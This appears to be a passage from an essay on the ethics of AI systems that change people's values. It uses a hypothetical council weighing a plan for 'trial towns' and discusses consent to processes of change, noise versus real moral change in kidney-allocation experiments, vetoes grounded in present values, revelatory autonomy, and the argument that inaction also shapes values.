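A simpler safeguard is to keep asking people who haven't moved. If the residents of a trial town want more towns like it and similar people outside don't, the residents' approval probably depends on having lived there. The council would then have reason to interpret that approval carefully, though it still couldn't tell whether living there had taught the residents something or replaced their values.

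### Consenting to the process

The ministers can't judge in advance the values the plan would give them, but they may be able to judge the process by which it would change them. The system could therefore ask them to consent to the process rather than the result. For this to work, the ministers need a way to tell legitimate processes from illegitimate ones without first deciding whether the new values are good.

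One possible test is how far a person directs the change herself, and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Bill, who set out to appreciate classical music, passes easily because he could have given up at any time. A man who came to love the same music in a cult that used drugs and psychological pressure would fail, even if he loved it just as much. A man whose video app kept recommending concerts until he was obsessed falls in between. Nobody forced him to watch, but he hadn't set out to change, and the app's owners profited from his watching.

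The test gives plausible results here, but other cases raise problems for it. People pick up the values of a new workplace or group of friends without meaning to, and few of them would call this illegitimate. An antidepressant can change what someone wants by acting directly on the brain, and she may be very glad of the change. Perhaps her consent to taking the drug is enough to make the change legitimate. But a person can also consent to a series of changes that ends in a terrible result. For example, a man who accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to kill will then be slightly more willing to take another.

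The ability to stop is also an imperfect guide to whether a change is legitimate. A parent can't undo having a child, but most people think becoming a parent is a legitimate way to change. A cult member may be free to leave but no longer want to.

It is also hard to consent to a process without considering where it leads. A minister might agree to attend a series of honest, open debates, then withdraw on learning that nine in ten past participants had stopped caring about their families. She would be objecting to the values people ended up with, even though she had no complaint about the process.

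The ministers could still reasonably insist that the system publish its methods and let residents leave the towns. These conditions would prevent a good deal of manipulation, but ten years without a career could still weaken someone's ambition even if nobody deceived or pressured her. The right to leave would also be of little use once the old cities had emptied.

### Telling real change from noise

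A test based on how people changed needs evidence of that change, which their choices may not provide. *Moral Change or Noise?*, released in November 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, reports an experiment on this problem. The 404 participants each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they made 60 choices about which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain from the transplant, their number of dependent children and their past drinking. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session.

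On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who saw a pair six times and answered by tossing a coin would do so about 34% of the time. People were less consistent on pairs where each patient had several advantages over the other.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then divided people by how steady their answers and models were. The 147 people who were steady in both ways came to rely on fewer features over time. They might have worked out what mattered most to them or got tired of reading about eight features, and their choices could look the same either way.

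Another 153 people were unsteady in both ways. AI models trained on some of the choices mispredicted other choices 5 to 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steady one, depending on the training method. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group also increased with time since the session that supplied the training data.

Some pairs came up twice in a session, which should help separate some of the noise from the change. If people contradict themselves more often a week apart than within a session, something has changed, though the cause could still be boredom. If the two rates are the same, there is no sign that their values have moved.

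The researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. This would probably help with decisions about kidneys, but the reasons people give can change along with their values, as they might for Paul and Healy's economics students. The experiment also covered only two weeks of hypothetical choices, and nothing in it was likely to transform anyone. If choices alone can't explain such small changes, they will explain even less about how ministers change over ten years in a new kind of town.

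### A veto for present values

The system would not have to interpret later approval if people could veto, on the basis of their present values, any plan that would transform them. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a right not to undergo transformative experiences. One example is Samuel, a seventeen-year-old who does well in high school and has enough credits to skip his last year and start university. Silver thinks that Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go early, even if it would make him happier, because he has become who he is partly through his own choices and is entitled to affirm that by not changing.

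Silver thinks people may forfeit the right by wronging others, as bullies do. He also thinks that Sarah Connor, the heroine of the film *The Terminator*, may well have a duty to have the son who is needed to save humanity, but that demanding that she do so would still wrong her.

If Silver is right, the ministers' seven refusals would count against the plan even if the system could prove that the ministers would later be glad of it. But a veto could lock in the values a person happens to hold at one time. Sebo and Paul point out that relying only on present preferences keeps deliberation simple, but seems arbitrary if the person expects to be at least as informed and rational in the future. They also warn that a cautious society might limit its goals to those it can already imagine and endorse.

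People might not notice that they were stuck. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the closer an AI assistant's picture of its user is to her values, the more she uses it, whether or not it serves her well. The user whose assistant had a fixed picture of her at 0 got stuck at 0.2 when conditions changed to favour 1. If we set the model's constants to 1, she uses the assistant with probability exp(−0.2²), or about 96% of the time, but gets only about 37% of the benefit she would get if she and the assistant had adapted. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The 37% figure depends on their assumption that people do best when their values suit their conditions, but the high rate of use does not.

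A veto rule must also specify when the values it relies on are held. If it uses the values people hold when the system starts, those values can constrain the system indefinitely. But the overseer can again drift ten units in ten steps if the rule uses whatever values she holds when each question comes up. A compromise is to require that each change be acceptable under both her current values and the ones she held five steps earlier. Suppose her current values allow moves of up to one unit, and her earlier values allow anything within three units of them. She would then get to 6 after ten steps instead of 10. This slows the drift, but she would keep drifting if the system kept proposing changes.

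### When one decision changes everyone

Akhlaghi (2022) argues in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* that people who want to change have a right to find out who they will become. Suppose Adam is thinking of becoming a father, and his brother Charlie considers trying to stop him. Charlie can't justify this by saying that fatherhood would be bad for Adam, because he can't know how it would turn out. Even if he could, it would be unclear whether the present or the future Adam's interests should count. Akhlaghi avoids both problems by giving the right to the present Adam, who faces the choice. This right gives Charlie a duty not to interfere with Adam's "autonomous self-making".

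Other moral considerations can outweigh this duty. Akhlaghi thinks we may stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to discover who they would become. The duty is also stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so it takes more to justify interfering with someone's decision to go to university than with their decision to try a cheeseburger for the first time.

Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference. It can violate the right when, for example, the persuader claims to know what the new life would be like for the other person. According to a summary by Christ's College, Cambridge, he accepts that people may sometimes give advice, such as factual information, when asked. On this view, the council's system could answer the ministers' questions about housing costs, but it should not tell them they will love the towns once they live there.

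Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, doubt that this right exists. They argue that it can't hold for many transformative choices and would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also argue that Akhlaghi's account relies on unavailable knowledge no less than its rivals do. This seems plausible, since deciding whether something outweighs Adam's right will often require estimating how badly things could go. But they agree with Akhlaghi that interfering in such choices, even by argument, is justified much less often than people suppose.

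Either version is hard to apply to the towns. Akhlaghi discusses only transformations that people choose, and most citizens would not be choosing this one. The council would also interfere with some people's self-making whatever it decided, because approving the plan would transform people who want to stay as they are, and refusing it would prevent others from finding out who they would become in a country without ordinary jobs.

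Giving every citizen a veto would block almost any plan. If each of 1,000 people has a 99% chance of accepting a change, independently of the others, the chance that they all accept it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

The council could do better by splitting up the decision. Volunteers could move to the towns while everyone else kept their homes and jobs. This would respect both groups as long as few people moved. If half the country left, the people who stayed would lose offices and friends, and they might be transformed as well. Akhlaghi's duty would still be a reason to let people opt out where possible, and to keep the system from campaigning for its own plan. But the country would need a fair procedure, such as a vote, to decide between the two groups, and some protection for the losing side.

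### Doing nothing also changes people

Asking permission, going slowly and allowing vetoes all make the system more likely to do nothing, but people's values keep changing when it does nothing. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment from before the 2018 US election, in which people who stopped using Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Leaving them on Facebook would have influenced them too. The ministers' ambitions probably come in part from growing up in a country where careers bring money and respect. If the system leaves that country alone, it will help pass the same ambitions on to the next generation.

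Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that using non-intervention as the baseline can leave existing harms in place, such as addiction and discrimination. In those cases, a system may have to intervene to give people more control over their lives.

Waiting should still be treated differently from going ahead with the towns, because it is easier to reverse. If the council waits five years, it loses whatever good the towns would have done in that time, but it can probably still build them. If it moves most of the country and regrets it, it can't easily bring back the old cities and careers. Kanwal and Tran propose that the less certain a system is about what people want, the more it should preserve their options, including their ability to develop different values. Here, that favours waiting, though it might favour acting if machines were already replacing workers and the council had no other plan for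 those workers.
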